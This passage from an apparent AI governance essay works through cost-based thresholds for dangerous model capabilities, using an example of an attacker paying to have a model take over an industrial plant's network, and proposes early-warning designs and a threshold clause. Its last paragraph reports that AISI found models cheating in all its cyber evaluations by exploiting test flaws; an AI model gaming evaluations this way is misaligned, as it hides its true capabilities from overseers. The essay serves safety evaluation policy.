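A third rule projects costs two years ahead. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a 50% chance of success will cost about $1,900 by then, and the threshold counts as crossed today. But much of that fall would come from newer models. If the attacker had to use this model and its running costs fell only threefold a year (an invented rate), the same chance would cost about $35,000, and the threshold would not count as crossed.

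To decide which result is sensible, let q be the probability that a relevant attacker can afford the task, and let k be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards are worthwhile if the expected cost of a miss is greater than that of a false alarm:

q × k > 1 − q, or q > 1 / (1 + k)

The $10,000 figure is only the evaluators' best guess. Suppose they think the true budget is equally likely to be higher or lower, with about a one-in-six chance that it exceeds $100,000. The calculation uses a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The table shows how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify safeguards.

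| Rule | Cost of a 50% chance | Threshold crossed? | Chance an attacker can afford it | Safeguards justified if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cost | $316,000 | Yes | 7% | 14 |
| Realistic cost today | $316,000 | No | 7% | 14 |
| Realistic cost in two years, 13-fold yearly fall | $1,900 | Yes | 77% | 0.3 |
| Realistic cost in two years, threefold yearly fall | $35,000 | No | 29% | 2.4 |

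The any-cost and realistic-cost rules lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should wait for now, as the realistic-cost rule implies. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the developer should act at once, as the any-cost rule implies. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as projected, safeguards are justified even if a false alarm is somewhat worse than a miss.

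The developer can build k into the realistic-cost rule by setting b* at the amount that attackers have a 1/(1 + k) chance of exceeding. In this example, b* is $10,000 if the two errors are equally bad, about $216,000 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, $2.1 million if it is 100 times as bad, and $12 million if it is 1,000 times as bad. With tuning held fixed, the realistic-cost rule approaches the any-cost rule as k grows without limit, which would mean accepting any number of false alarms to avoid a miss.

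The formula makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because these budgets depend heavily on the assumed chance of meeting a very rich attacker, which is hard to measure. If the one-in-six chance applied to budgets above $30,000 instead of $100,000, the b* for a k of 100 would fall from $2.1 million to about $129,000.

k also depends on what the developer must do when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to improve its misuse filters, a false alarm costs little and k is high. If it has to stop selling its best model, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars and k is much lower. The same developer could therefore reasonably use a higher b* for a cheap safeguard than for a pause.

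### Designs that combine the two rules

A developer could compromise by publishing the capability curve, which AISI prefers to a single score, along with the cost at which the model reaches the threshold. In the example, the developer would report that the model reaches 50% at $316,000 without tuning. Readers who think attackers have more money than the developer assumes could then judge for themselves, and anyone could update the cost when prices change.

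The developer would also have to say how it spent the budget. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to justify choices such as feedback and repeated attempts in terms of the user or attacker in question.

Publishing the curve has two drawbacks. A price and a working method could help attackers plan, so for the most dangerous tasks the developer might give the full curve only to a regulator. The curve also doesn't commit the developer to do anything, so the policy still needs a trigger, although the curve makes that trigger easier to check.

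Another design uses a high budget for an early warning and a lower one for a binding trigger. Suppose the developer sets the warning at $1 million and the binding trigger at $70,000, which is seven times the original b* to allow for falling costs. The model in the example has crossed the warning threshold but not the binding one. The developer would prepare safeguards and test more often, but it could keep selling the model.

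How much notice this gives depends on the ratio between the two budgets and on how fast costs fall. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a task that has just become possible for $1 million will cost $70,000 in about a year. If they fall 75-fold, it will take about seven months. A new model can also pass both levels at once, so the design doesn't guarantee any notice.

An early warning needs to trigger a required action, because otherwise a company can note the warning and carry on. The action should be undemanding enough that the company has little reason to avoid the warning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from May 2025 offers a partial precedent, since it let the company act first and investigate more thoroughly afterwards. When the company moved a model to ASL-3, it also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards.

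Early warnings could also come from testing simpler skills instead of spending more on elicitation. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing today's loosely defined capability thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities", which are components of the dangerous ones. These could appear in cheap tests before a model can do the whole task. However, it is hard to know which skills reliably come first. A high-budget test avoids this problem by measuring the task itself, but it costs more.

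Budgets can also vary with access, because the developer of an open model must allow for years of falling costs. If running costs fell threefold a year, a 50% chance at the plant in the example would cost about $11,700 after three years. That is slightly above the original b* of $10,000, but attackers would have a 47% chance of affording it. Safeguards would then be justified if a miss were even slightly worse than a false alarm. This calculation doesn't include tuning by outsiders.

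This design fits the evidence better than a single budget does, but a developer that sets a low budget for a hosted model should have to show that the weights are secure.

Ord suggests a similar combination for laws based on training compute. A law could cover all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to make use of long runs. He concedes that this would make the rule less clear-cut. His alternative is a capability threshold that assumes a significant inference budget. He thinks the EU's AI Act would allow such a threshold but California's SB 53 would not.

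### A model threshold clause

The British government has recommended that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has met a threshold. Pistillo cites this guidance in his criticism of vague policies. Even a detailed threshold can fall short of it, as Anthropic found in April 2026, when it had to clarify its threshold for automated research after readers raised questions about the wording. A clause that meets the standard for costs could read:

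> A model has reached this threshold if, at any time in the next ____ (period covered), someone with ____ (access) could spend no more than ____ on tuning it and then use it to ____ (task). The success rate must be at least ____ per target, and the average cost per success, including failed attempts, must be no more than ____.

For the industrial plant, a developer that considers a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm could fill in the blanks this way:

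| Blank | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | A paying customer of the hosted model |
| Task | Take control of a particular defended industrial plant's network |
| Success rate | 50% |
| Cost per success | $430,000 |
| Tuning allowance | None |
| Period covered | Nine months |

The threshold cost per success is based on b*, which is about $216,000 when k is ten. If an attacker spends that much on each plant and succeeds half the time, each success costs about $430,000. The model in the example costs up to about $630,000 per success at today's prices, so it hasn't reached the threshold. But if its running costs fall threefold a year, it will reach the threshold in about four months. Because the clause covers the next nine months, the developer would have to apply the safeguards now.

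The clause needs both a success rate and a cost because attackers have different aims. Someone who wants to damage a particular plant needs a good chance of succeeding there. An extortionist who would accept any plant could spend $2,700 on each, succeed about 9% of the time, and pay only about $31,000 per success. A clause requiring a 50% success rate would miss this danger. For attackers with many possible targets, the developer should set the success rate much lower, perhaps at 5%, and use the cost per success as the main limit.

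The developer should also specify whether the cost per success includes the time experts spend checking results, and whether the tuning allowance covers data and engineers as well as computation.

Evaluators should read the successful runs before counting them. AISI reports finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model found the answer through a flaw in the test, the run doesn't show that it could break into a real plant for the same money. Evaluators should fix the flaw and repeat the run, since dismissing it as a failure could hide a capability the model would have shown without the shortcut.
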